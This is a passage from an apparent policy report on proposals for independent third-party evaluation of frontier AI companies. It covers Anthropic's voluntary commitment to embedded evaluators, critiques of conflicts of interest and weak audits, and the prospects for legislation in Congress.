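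Amodei reports that Anthropic has already taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. It had committed itself to embedded evaluators in September.

A legal right of entry for METR or another evaluator would have an advantage over that commitment, because a company could no longer respond to a harsh report by not inviting the evaluator back. But the law would have to specify who appoints the evaluator, or a company could comply by admitting the least demanding one.

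Anthropic would also benefit from a law that imposed on its rivals the burdens it has already accepted. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to check Amodei's plan for terms that favour Anthropic, but the company's conflict of interest doesn't make outside testing a bad idea.

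Evelyn Aswad, a law professor who has co-chaired Meta's company-funded Oversight Board, asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. METR's willingness to publish unwelcome findings about Anthropic is a good sign. A harder test would be whether METR kept its access after a report that delayed a major release. While access remains voluntary, Anthropic would make that decision.

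Some critics worry that even compulsory assessment could serve the companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company that passed a narrow audit could cite it in court as proof that it had been careful. A law could reduce this risk by having a public body set the audit's scope and by stating that passing the audit is no defence against a lawsuit.

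Congress has not passed such a law. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026) expects in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the outlook will change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, though the White House could still resist a bill.
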